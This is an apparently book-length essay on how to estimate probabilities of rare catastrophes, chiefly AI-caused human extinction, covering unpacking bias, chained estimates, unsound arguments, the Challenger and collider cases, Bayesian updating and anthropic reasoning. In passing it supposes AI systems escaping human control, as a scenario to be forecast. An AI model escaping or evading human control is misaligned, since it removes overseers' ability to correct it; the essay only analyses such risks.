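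In one experiment, people estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to various causes. One group gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. Another group gave 58% to natural causes as a whole.

Unpacking can make estimates better or worse. In the death statistics that Slovic and colleagues used, disease accounts for about 92% of American deaths, so the list brought people closer to the truth. But an estimate of 58% for natural causes leaves 42% for accidents, homicide and suicide, which is already about five times too high. Listing those causes separately would probably raise that figure further.

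Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking a hypothesis into specific cases raises its judged probability, and that unpacking its alternative lowers it. Catastrophe therefore tends to seem more likely when an author lists twelve ways in which AI could kill everyone and sums up the alternative as "or we might be fine", and less likely when the author lists twelve safeguards and sums up the danger as "a robot uprising". Unpacking has a smaller effect when people estimate frequencies, so it helps to ask how many of 1,000 possible futures contain the outcome.

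### Adding up too many routes

Someone who knows that a catastrophe can happen in many ways may make the opposite of Silver's mistake, sometimes called the reverse multiple-stage fallacy. They divide the outcome into many routes, give each a slightly inflated probability and combine them into a large total.

Suppose twenty independent routes lead to an outcome, each with a true probability of 0.2%. The outcome then has a probability of 3.9%. A forecaster who finds it hard to think in fractions of a percent gives each route 2%, and so gives the outcome 33%. With a hundred independent routes, anyone who refuses to go below 1% for any route will give the outcome a probability of at least 63%, however weak the evidence for each one.

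Few people do this sum explicitly. More often, someone says that things can go wrong in many ways and leaves readers to estimate the total, so there are no numbers to check. Publicity can make this problem worse. Slovic and his co-authors describe scientists who raised remote dangers of early genetic engineering and came to regret it, because the scarier a scenario was, the more attention it got, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

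The best protection against counting the same danger twice is to put the routes in order and estimate each one only for the cases that the earlier routes leave out:

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B and not A) + P(C and neither A nor B).

Suppose A, B and C have probabilities of 10%, 8% and 6%. If A also happens in half of the cases where B happens, B adds 4 percentage points. If A or B also happens in two thirds of the cases where C happens, C adds 2. The probability that at least one of the three happens is then 16%, while adding their separate probabilities gives 24%.

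This does not help if every number is inflated. A forecaster can check for this by merging the twenty routes into four broad groups, estimating each group afresh and comparing the totals. A large difference shows that the length of the list has influenced the answer, but not which total is right. Writing down what would have to go wrong along each route also helps. A route that seemed 2% likely when described in a phrase may turn out to need three further steps, each with its own conditional probability.

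### Writing the question both ways

A forecaster can test a chain estimate without any knowledge of AI. They can estimate the probability of catastrophe from a chain of things that must happen, then separately estimate the probability of avoiding it from a chain of things that must go right, and check the sum, which must be 100%.

Suppose someone lists five steps to catastrophe at 60% each and five steps to safety at 70% each. The products are 7.8% and 16.8%, which leaves about 75% unaccounted for. Either some of the numbers are too low, or many possible futures fit neither list. The sum can also exceed 100%. With five steps at 95% in each chain, both products are 77%, and the sum is 155%.

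The missing 75% may not divide in the same proportion as the two figures, so scaling them up to 32% and 68% may not repair the first result. The forecaster has to consider what could happen in those futures. Perhaps developers never solve the technical problem but nobody builds a dangerous system either, which counts as safe. Or perhaps they solve it and one company ignores the solution, which may count as catastrophic.

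The test is useful only if both chains are written out in full. Tversky and Koehler found that when people judge two complementary hypotheses, their answers add up to about 100%. Someone who only asks "How likely is catastrophe?" and then "How likely is its avoidance?" will therefore usually get numbers that add up, even if neither is sensible. Two full chains that add up to 100% may also both be wrong, since 1% and 99% would pass the test, and so would 50% and 50%.

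A vote by three people shows that an outcome and its opposite can both be genuine conjunctions. Ann, Ben and Carla vote on a proposal, each is equally likely to vote yes or no, and the votes are independent. The proposal passes exactly when three conditions hold:

1. Ann or Ben votes yes.
2. Ann or Carla votes yes.
3. Ben or Carla votes yes.

It fails exactly when the same three conditions hold with "no" in place of "yes". Each condition has a probability of 3/4, so multiplying without conditioning gives 42% for passing and 42% for failing, a total of 84%. With the conditional probabilities, the product is 3/4 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 1/2 for each outcome.

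One can divide both the proposal's passing and its failing into three requirements, so calling its passing conjunctive gives no reason to think it will probably fail. The word describes how someone divided the question. Similarly, a critic can list what an AI would have to do to cause extinction, and Nate Soares, a researcher who expects extinction, can list what people would have to get right to survive. Neither list shows which outcome is more probable until someone defends the conditional probabilities in it.

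EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls conjunctive and disjunctive models simplifying assumptions, because a real disaster may happen if A and B are both true or if C is true. If A and B together have a probability of 20% and C independently has 10%, the disaster has a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. Calling the disaster conjunctive draws attention to the 20%, but readers can't tell from the word "disjunctive" how likely either route is.

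### Routes nobody has listed

The upper bound applies only to a complete list, and nobody has a complete list of the ways civilisation could end. Scientists who drew one up in 1930 would have left out nuclear war and engineered pandemics, since nuclear fission was unknown until 1938 and genetic engineering came decades later. Researchers first described nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, nearly forty years after the first atomic bombs.

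Engineers miss routes to failure even in machines they designed. Slovic and his co-authors report that the designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. They also describe how dams and levees encouraged people to build on flood plains. Floods became rarer but did so much more damage that the average yearly loss rose.

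A forecaster can allow for unlisted routes by adding a term for them:

P(outcome) = P(at least one listed route) + P(an unlisted route and no listed one).

The size of the second term depends partly on how broad the listed routes are. A list containing only *AI 2027* omits nearly every way in which AI could cause extinction, while one containing "an AI system escapes human control by any means" already covers many routes that nobody has imagined. The fault-tree results suggest that people will make the second term too small, but they do not justify any particular value, and a large number for unknown dangers would be as arbitrary as zero. Lists also omit ways for a catastrophe to be averted, as a list of the safeguards at Browns Ferry would have omitted the operators' improvisation.

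*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reduce the number of AI catastrophes that no one has imagined. It divides catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that "God alone knows". In each round of the proposed procedure, one team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and cost. An agency combines these estimates with data on real events, publishes the result and commissions another story.

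American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one official exercise, they were asked to estimate their losses from a kind of attack that has never happened, in which a car bomb spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The exercise specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind.

Carpenter and his co-authors also calculate what an analyst misses by not speculating. Let λ be the number of events of some imagined kind expected per year, ξ the average loss from each, and π the chance that the analyst notices this kind of event anyway. The error in the expected yearly loss, compared with the speculators' estimate, is

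(π − 1) × λ × ξ.

Suppose an event happens once every 50 years on average and costs $50 billion, for an expected loss of $1 billion a year. An analyst with a one-in-four chance of noticing this possibility will underestimate the loss by $750 million a year on average. But the formula measures the error against the speculators' estimate, so it cannot show that their estimate is right.

They may well be too anxious, a possibility Carpenter and his colleagues consider. Their main safeguard is to keep the underwriters separate from the writers, so that the underwriters can be sceptical of a frightening story and give it a probability close to zero. This should help, but the underwriters still read the story, and the experiments on Linda and on unpacking suggest that its details will influence them too. The underwriters would do better to estimate the probability of the whole class first, such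 as any radioactive attack on any American city, and then ask what share of it the Atlanta story represents.

The method also cannot measure catastrophes no one has imagined. Carpenter and his co-authors warn that people who have speculated at length may underestimate these, while someone who has never tried might assume they are very large.

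## Allowing for uncertain inputs and a mistaken argument

A forecaster who conditions each step on the earlier ones and counts every route they can think of may still be unsure of the numbers. A step they put at 50% might deserve 10% or 90%. Their argument may also contain a mistake, such as a missing cause or an arithmetic error. Uncertainty about the inputs often leaves the final probability unchanged, but even a small chance that the argument is wrong can make a very low probability a thousand times higher.

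### Average risk and typical risk

Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and the forecaster thinks the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If the three values are independent, the possibilities are:

| Steps with a probability of 0.9 | Chance of this case | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1/8 | 0.729 |
| Two | 3/8 | 0.081 |
| One | 3/8 | 0.009 |
| None | 1/8 | 0.001 |

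Weighting each probability by the chance of its case gives an average of 0.125, the same as multiplying the averages for each step (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). But in half of the cases the probability is 0.009 or less, and the median lies between 0.009 and 0.081. If the forecaster later learns the true values, there is a seven in eight chance that the risk will be lower than 0.125.

If a common cause makes the three values all high or all low, the probability of catastrophe is either 0.729 or 0.001, and the average rises to 0.365.

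A decision about whether to guard against the catastrophe should use the average probability rather than the median. Suppose there were 8,000 unrelated forecasts of this kind, with independent step probabilities. About 1,000 of the catastrophes would happen, about 729 of them in the 1,000 cases where every step has a probability of 0.9. An insurer who set premiums by the median risk would collect too little to cover the claims.

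The spread still matters to anyone who can find out more before acting. If a precaution costs $5 million and prevents a loss of $100 million, it is worth buying at a risk of 12.5%. But a study that revealed the three values would let the buyer skip the precaution in the half of cases where the risk is below 1%. This would cut the average total cost from $5 million to $2.85 million, so the study is worth up to $2.15 million.

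### Why the galaxy may be empty

The Drake equation is a well-known example of a calculation with uncertain factors. It estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, and the number of years for which a civilisation remains detectable. The Milky Way has so many stars that other civilisations seem almost bound to exist, yet nobody has found any sign of one. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from using a single number for each factor.

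Sandberg and colleagues begin with an invented example in which nine factors multiply to give the probability that a star has a civilisation. Each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is set to its average of 0.1, the probability is one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none would be about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they instead draw each factor at random many times, the galaxy is empty 21.45% of the time.

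The average number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, but the random draws make an empty galaxy more likely. A few low factors can leave almost every star barren in some draws, while other draws produce thousands of civilisations and keep the average at 100. Uncertainty about a yearly risk lowers the chance of a catastrophe within a century for the same reason.

For the real galaxy, Sandberg and colleagues gave by far the widest range to the origin of life, which they think is uncertain by at least 200 powers of ten. The expected number of civilisations then averaged 27 million, but its median was 0.32, and there was a 52% chance that it was below 1. When they drew each factor from earlier researchers' published estimates, that chance was 30%. The result depends on how much weight they gave to extremely low values for the origin of life, which is a matter of judgement. It depends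 much less on the other factors, since the chance was still 41% with the most optimistic published figure for each of them.

The calculation also bears on human extinction, because one explanation for the silence is that civilisations soon destroy themselves. Sandberg and colleagues found that the silence mainly lowers the estimate of how often life begins, because that factor is the most uncertain. It hardly changes the estimate of how long civilisations last.

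The 21.45% in their example is an average over all the values the factors might have. Applying the same method to a single catastrophe means averaging the probability of that catastrophe. If the inputs are independent, this average is exactly the product of the inputs' averages, as in the three-step example, so uncertainty around those averages does not change the result.

### A survey of AI risk

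*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, uses the method of the Fermi paper but reports a different kind of average. Its author asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probabilities of six steps to a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control AI, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence. The steps come from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The average estimates for the steps ranged from 57.0% to 97.2%, and the product of the six averages was 18.7%.

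The author then constructed 5,000 artificial forecasts, using a randomly chosen person's answer for each step. Slightly more than half of these forecasts put the risk below 3%. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of their odds, converted back to a probability. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. For example, forecasts of 1% and 50% have odds of 1/99 and 1. The square root of their product is about 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 9%, while the ordinary average of the two forecasts is 25.5%.

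The same survey gives very different results depending on how one combines the answers:

| Method | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Ask directly for the probability of catastrophe and average the answers | 23.2% |
| Average the answers for each step and multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's six answers and take the ordinary average | 17.3% |
| Take the ordinary average of the 5,000 artificial forecasts | 9.7% |
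| Take the geometric mean of the odds in those forecasts | 1.6% |

The averages in the first two rows also use the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to answers close to 100% than an ordinary average does. That is why the second row is so much higher than the fourth.

The fall from 17.3% to 9.7% comes from mixing different people's answers. Someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about others, and mixing removes this correlation, just as treating the three values as independent lowers the average from 0.365 to 0.125. Mixing makes sense if people's errors on different steps are unrelated, but less so if the pessimists and the optimists have different overall views of AI, one of which is roughly right.

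The fall from 9.7% to 1.6% comes only from changing the kind of average. The geometric mean of odds may be a good way to pool several people's opinions about one event, but it does not give the probability implied by a range of possible risks. In about 5% of the artificial forecasts, the risk was 50% or more. Those forecasts alone contribute at least 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, to the overall probability, which is more than the headline 1.6%.

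The essay is more convincing when it describes the typical case and recommends finding out whether the true risk is high or low. It also warns that even 1.6% would be far from negligible, and compares it to donating bone marrow to a stranger with a 1.6% chance of dying. But a spread of opinion differs from a spread of possible risks. A person who thinks the outcome depends on something like a coin toss will answer 50%, and so will a person who thinks AI is equally likely to be certainly fatal or certainly safe. The survey cannot distinguish them, although research could settle the question only for the second person.

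### The chance that the argument is unsound

All of these calculations assume that the steps are the right ones and the arithmetic is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to drop this assumption. Let X be a catastrophe and A the claim that a report's argument about it is sound. X can happen with A true or with A false, and these cases exclude each other, so

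P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

By the definition of conditional probability, this is the same as

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

A report gives only P(X|A). Suppose it puts this at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is unsound, and one chance in a thousand of the catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³,

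which is just over one in a million, or about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the report had been unsound.

The hardest value to estimate is P(X|not A), the probability that the reader would assign to the catastrophe after learning that the argument was mistaken. It may be very low, since many flawed arguments still reach a true conclusion. But P(X) cannot be lower than P(X|not A) × P(not A), however small the report's own figure is.

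Marcus's estimate of one in 26 billion for the darker ending of *AI 2027*, for example, assumes that his eight conditions are independent. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in 100 chance that this or another assumption is badly wrong, and would give the ending a probability of one in 1,000 if it were. Their overall probability for the ending should then be at least one in 100,000, about 260,000 times his figure.

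### How often experts make mistakes

Ord and colleagues collected several kinds of evidence about error rates:

- Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. A statistical model suggests that the figure would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.
- Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time when they give a drug.
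- In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.
- Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use found error rates of around 88%.

A rounding error rarely overturns a conclusion, so 11% and 88% are much too high as estimates of P(not A). The retraction rate is probably too low, because journals retract only papers with serious flaws that someone has noticed. Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand may be optimistic.

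They also divide the ways an argument can fail into faults of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but the physics of his time did not include radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric units. If the theory has a 99% chance of being right, the model has a 99% chance given that the theory is right, and the calculation has a 99% chance given that both are right, the argument has about a 3% chance of being unsound.

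### Particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider began operating, physicists considered whether it might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. An influential analysis put the probability of this catastrophe below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the analysis. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%.

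The safety case did turn out to have a flaw. It relied on the fact that the Earth and other bodies have survived natural collisions with cosmic rays. But observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so they would see the same record even if such collisions often destroyed planets. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the argument when the collider had been running for five years. They put the risk from colliders at less than one in a trillion per year, an even lower limit than before. The episode is evidence that P(not A) is not tiny. It is also evidence that P(X|not A) can be tiny, since the conclusion that the collider was safe still held after the flaw was corrected.

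The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider was that it would create a dangerous black hole. A 2008 analysis gave three arguments that it was safe. Black holes this small should evaporate at once. If they did not, they would have to lose their electric charge quickly to be more dangerous than those made by cosmic rays, and known physics gives them no way to do so. If they could lose it, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

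Ord and colleagues praised this approach but wanted further work before anyone relied on it. They used an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, this limit requires the probability of destroying the Earth to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if P(not A) is only 1 in 10,000, P(X|not A) has to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without an argument.

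This is the weakest part of the paper's case. Most mistakes in the analysis would not make black holes more dangerous, so a value well below 0.15% seems defensible, though zero does not. The collider has since run for years without disaster, but that hardly helps to decide between a risk of one in a million and one in a billion, since a safe record was very likely either way.

### The Space Shuttle

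An unsound estimate concealed a real danger in the case of the Space Shuttle. *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100 and NASA's managers at about 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th Shuttle flight, and at the same figure the chance of a loss within the first 25 flights would have been about 1 in 4,000.

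The managers' figure already had evidence against it. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the Shuttle's boosters, 121 had failed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for mature designs, and doubted that any amount of care could reduce it to 1 in 1,000. Weeks before the accident, a federal safety panel had put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*.

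NASA officials answered that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They also took earlier flights as proof of safety. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal by a third of its radius. In tests, a seal failed only when the damage was three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, and that nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight.

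In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, NASA recalculated the risks of the early flights using what it had learned in 30 years of operations. collectSPACE reports the results as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. At those rates, the first 24 flights had only about a 7% chance of all returning safely, so either NASA was lucky or the new figures are somewhat too high. Over a longer period, two shuttles were lost in 113 flights, according to the 2004 article *NASA Works to Lower Shuttle, ISS Flight Risk*. That is about 1 in 57, much closer to the engineers' estimate than to the managers'.

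Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, point out that formal risk studies made after *Challenger* still gave much lower probabilities of failure than the later recalculation. They blame much of the gap on the studies' neglect of human causes, such as inadequate testing, which they consider the main source of launch failures.

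### Doubt about high estimates

The formula moves every estimate towards P(X|not A), so it also lowers very high ones. Suppose someone argues that human extinction through AI is 99.9% likely. If the argument has a 20% chance of being unsound, and extinction is 10% likely in that case, the overall probability is 0.999 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 82%. Moderate estimates can rise or fall. An estimate of 10% falls to 7.3% if the argument behind it has a 30% chance of being unsound and catastrophe is 1% likely in that case.

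Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their argument might be wrong too. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, and that readers should then accept the report's estimate of one in a billion. The probability becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still about a hundred times the report's estimate.

### When a very low probability is justified

None of this makes 1% the lowest probability anyone should give. In a lottery with ten million tickets and one prize, someone who gave each ticket a 1% chance would have to expect 100,000 winners. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* criticises people who assume a minimum of 1% or 5% for unprecedented disasters. The chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. The essay adds that probabilities in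 many large and complex systems are also close to 0 or 1, except in a narrow range of conditions.

The AI researcher Neel Nanda objects that however large a system is, the reasoning about it is small and could be mistaken. From the New World replies that overturning a well-supported figure takes contrary evidence or a definite flaw in the method. But a reader who knows how often such methods fail can allow for a flaw without finding it. If there is one chance in a million that someone has replaced all 40 coins with two-headed ones, the probability of 40 heads is at least one in a million, about a million times the calculated figure. This is still far below 1%, so the essay is right to reject 1% as a minimum.

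The results in such examples depend mostly on the assumption of independence. Nautilus describes a telephone network with a million users, each connected 1% of the time, so average demand is 10,000 lines. If people make their calls independently, 10,500 lines limit overloads to about two minutes a year. But if an emergency raises each person's chance of being on the phone from 1% to 1.1% for one hour a year, average demand during that hour is 11,000 lines, and the network is overloaded for almost the whole hour.

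A long record without failures can also support a very low probability. With 95% confidence, n trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above roughly 3/n. The 24 successful Shuttle flights before the *Challenger* disaster could rule out only rates above about 12%. Supporting a rate of 1 in 100,000 this way would have taken about 300,000 flights without a failure. The case against AI catastrophe in *From the New World* relies partly on earlier scientific and industrial revolutions, which slowed down long before producing anything like superintelligence. These few revolutions are some evidence that AI will do the same, but they cannot support a probability of one in a trillion.

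Events with no precedent in human history can have well-supported low probabilities if other data bear on them directly. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an online essay, gives the example of asteroid impacts, where people who start with very different priors end up with nearly the same probability once they have enough data. No comparable data yet constrain the probability of an AI catastrophe.

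Several independent arguments can also justify more confidence than one. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in a million. If a tenth of their flaws are shared, perhaps because both rely on the same theory, that chance rises to about 1 in 10,000. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations and asking a separate team to argue that the danger is real. They also suggest testing a model of catastrophe on smaller and more common disasters. For example, someone with a model of how AI systems escape control could use it to predict minor accidents and compare the predictions with what happens.

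## Updating a low prior on evidence

Comparing predictions with events can change a probability a great deal, even one that started very low. Bayes's rule gives the size of the change, and it is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For the commuter who has missed her train, the prior odds of a late bus are 1 to 4 and the likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.05, or 14. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of 14 to 4, or 78%, as before.

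### Odds and bits

Bits turn this multiplication into addition. A likelihood ratio of 2 is one bit of evidence, a ratio of 4 is two bits, and a ratio of 2ᵏ is k bits. Suppose a hypothesis about AI carries a simplicity penalty of 20 bits, which gives it prior odds of about one to a million. Evidence in its favour then has these effects:

| Evidence | Posterior probability |
|---|---|
| None | about 1 in a million |
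| 10 bits | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 bits | 50% |
| 25 bits | 97% |
| 30 bits | 99.9% |

Twenty independent observations, each twice as probable under the hypothesis as under its negation, would supply 20 bits of evidence, which is exactly enough to cancel a 20-bit penalty.

### How often evidence is that strong

A single sentence can supply more than 20 bits of evidence. In *Strong Evidence is Common*, Mark Xu gives the example of telling a stranger his name. He puts the prior odds that someone is called Mark Xu at one to a million, and guesses that the stranger would afterwards bet at 20 to 1 that Xu's driving licence shows that name. Moving from the prior odds to 20 to 1 requires a likelihood ratio of 20 million, or about 24 bits.

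The evidence is strong because people with other names hardly ever say "Mark Xu". Suppose one person in 100 gives a false name and picks it at random from a million names. Someone with another name then says "Mark Xu" once in 100 million introductions, and the posterior odds are about 99 to 1.

Giving a famous name is weaker evidence, as a comment under Xu's post points out with the example of Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister. If his name is as rare as Xu's but accounts for one in 100 of the false names people give, the posterior odds that someone who gives it is telling the truth are only about 1 to 100. Another comment points out that if one person in 1,000 is an identity thief with a perfect forged licence, inspecting a licence can't make anyone more than 99.9% sure of the holder's name.

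*Weak Evidence is Common*, a half-joking reply, gives the example of someone who denies being evil. The denial provides less than one bit of evidence, since an evil person would say the same. Strong evidence is common when a question has thousands of possible answers and the source is honest, but much rarer when the question is yes-or-no and the source is unreliable. Whether AI will cause human extinction is a yes-or-no question, and many of the people who answer it have something to gain.

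Repetition also adds less evidence than it seems to. Someone who gives a false name once will probably give the same one to the next person. Ten forecasters who have all read the same report likewise provide much less than ten times the evidence of one.

### Arguments and stories

A persuasive argument is usually weak evidence, because clever people can find persuasive arguments for false conclusions. If they could find one 90% of the time when the conclusion is true and 60% of the time when it is false, hearing one gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5, or about 0.6 bits of evidence. A vivid story is even weaker evidence. *AI 2027* has both a fatal ending and one that humanity survives, so the vividness of either ending is little evidence that it will happen.

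An observation is usually stronger evidence because the person making the case did not choose the result. That advantage shrinks if they chose which observations to report.

Arguments can still justify large changes of mind by showing what known facts imply. The failures of earlier solid-fuel rockets were on record before Feynman cited them against NASA's managers. Anyone who had accepted the managers' risk estimate had good reason to abandon it on reading his argument, but most of that reason was the rockets' failure record. A valid proof can also justify a large change of mind, since it cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

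### Which claim is extraordinary?

In these terms, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" means that a claim with a very low prior needs a very high likelihood ratio before anyone should believe it. The maxim is correct, but the evidence need not be dramatic, as Xu's example shows. The maxim also does not supply the prior, so we cannot use it to tell which side is making the extraordinary claim.

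In September 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, replied that the figure has no data behind it and lends authority to "an otherwise wild claim". Her complaint about data is fair, but it applies equally to a critic who puts the chance at one in a million. Moving between 10% and one in a million takes about 17 bits of evidence in either direction.

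Verbal estimates hide such differences. *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that a study in the Lancet counts malicious use of AI and nuclear war as extinction threats this century but describes the likelihood of each as low. "Low" could mean 5% or one in a million, which are about 16 bits apart.

Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* objects to people who give an implausible claim a probability such as 1% without offering substantial new evidence. One of its examples is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that extinction risk is high now but will later fall to a very low level. The objection works if both sides agree that the claim starts out implausible. If they disagree about that, demanding extraordinary evidence only restates one side's prior, and each side has to offer reasons that the other can accept.

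### When a step in the chain comes true

Once someone observes a step in a chain estimate, its factor becomes 1. In the earlier example of five steps with a common cause, the catastrophe had a probability of 17.7% and the first step 41%. Observing the first step raises the probability of catastrophe to 0.177 / 0.41, or about 43%.

The later factors also have to change, as Silver's did once Trump had passed the early stages. If a forecaster had multiplied five factors of 0.41 and now replaced only the first with 1, the estimate would rise from 1.2% to just 2.8%.

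The more surprising a step was, the more its occurrence raises the probability of catastrophe. If everyone already gave the step a 99% chance, seeing it happen raises the probability of catastrophe by only about 1% of its previous value. A sceptic who always expected AI systems to become good at programming therefore has little reason to raise their estimate of catastrophe when it happens.

The possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must also average to the current estimate. If the first step is necessary and does not happen, the probability of catastrophe falls to zero. The average is therefore 0.41 × 43% + 0.59 × 0, which is again 17.7%. A forecaster who would raise the estimate whether or not the step happened has made a mistake.

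In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) raises his estimate of the probability of AI doom from 3.38% to 17.42%. He had reached the lower figure a year earlier by assigning probabilities to eleven claims that contradict the case for doom, such as that AI systems cannot go far beyond human intelligence. His calculation gave a 37.5% chance of doom, which he found far too high, so he marked it down to 3.38%. The later increase is equivalent to about 2.6 bits of evidence and the original markdown to about 4.1 bits, so his sense of what was plausible changed the estimate more than the revision a year later did.

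### What humanity's survival shows

A long record of survival is strong evidence about some risks. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes have a constant chance μ of ending the species in any year, the probability of surviving t years is about

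e^(−μt).

At an extinction rate of roughly 1 in 14,000 a year (0.000069), humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years is one in a million. At a negligible rate, survival is almost certain, so humanity's survival record favours a negligible rate over 1 in 14,000 by 20 bits. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long is 10%, so the record counts against that rate by only 3.3 bits. If the record begins with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, a rate of about 1 in 870,000 a year gives the same 10% chance.

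Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the natural risk of human extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. These limits are based on likelihoods, so someone with a strong enough prior for a high rate could reject even the weaker one. But other records are consistent with it. Fossil estimates for mammals go up to 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, which is an annual risk of about 1 in 560,000 for each species. De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, think that even the usual benchmark of one per million is too high. The survival of *Homo erectus* for over 1.7 million years also fits the weaker limit.

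One apparent exception is large volcanic eruptions, which may happen every 17,000 years, but most of them probably do not threaten extinction. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the enormous Toba eruption 74,000 years ago.

The limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, Kennedy's lower figure implies an extinction risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times the most cautious limit on natural extinction risk. The 81 years since the first atomic bombs rule out, with 95% confidence, only a constant extinction risk above roughly 3.7% a year. Ten years with a new kind of AI would rule out only risks above about 26% a year, and the risk is unlikely to stay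 constant as the systems become more capable.

### Does survival bias the record?

If humanity had gone extinct in the past, nobody would be here to find the evidence. Some researchers conclude that the record therefore makes the world look safer than it is. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that people underestimate the risk of catastrophe as a result. In 2010 Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom introduced the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody could observe.

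Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this bias could matter by supposing that humans need some time to become able to study their own past. If that ability arrives by chance at a constant rate, correcting for the bias raises the limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two. If the extinction rate were high, the few species that developed the ability before dying out would have done so early and would see a short record. A long record stops being evidence against a high extinction rate only if the ability almost never arrives early, for instance if it always takes about 200,000 years. They find this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

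Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where nothing threatens extinction. Both study the record of volcanic eruptions on Earth. Jill would exist whatever had happened there, so she can clearly treat Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack has the same evidence, except that he also knows he is Jack, which has no bearing on volcanoes. So Jack should reach the same conclusion.

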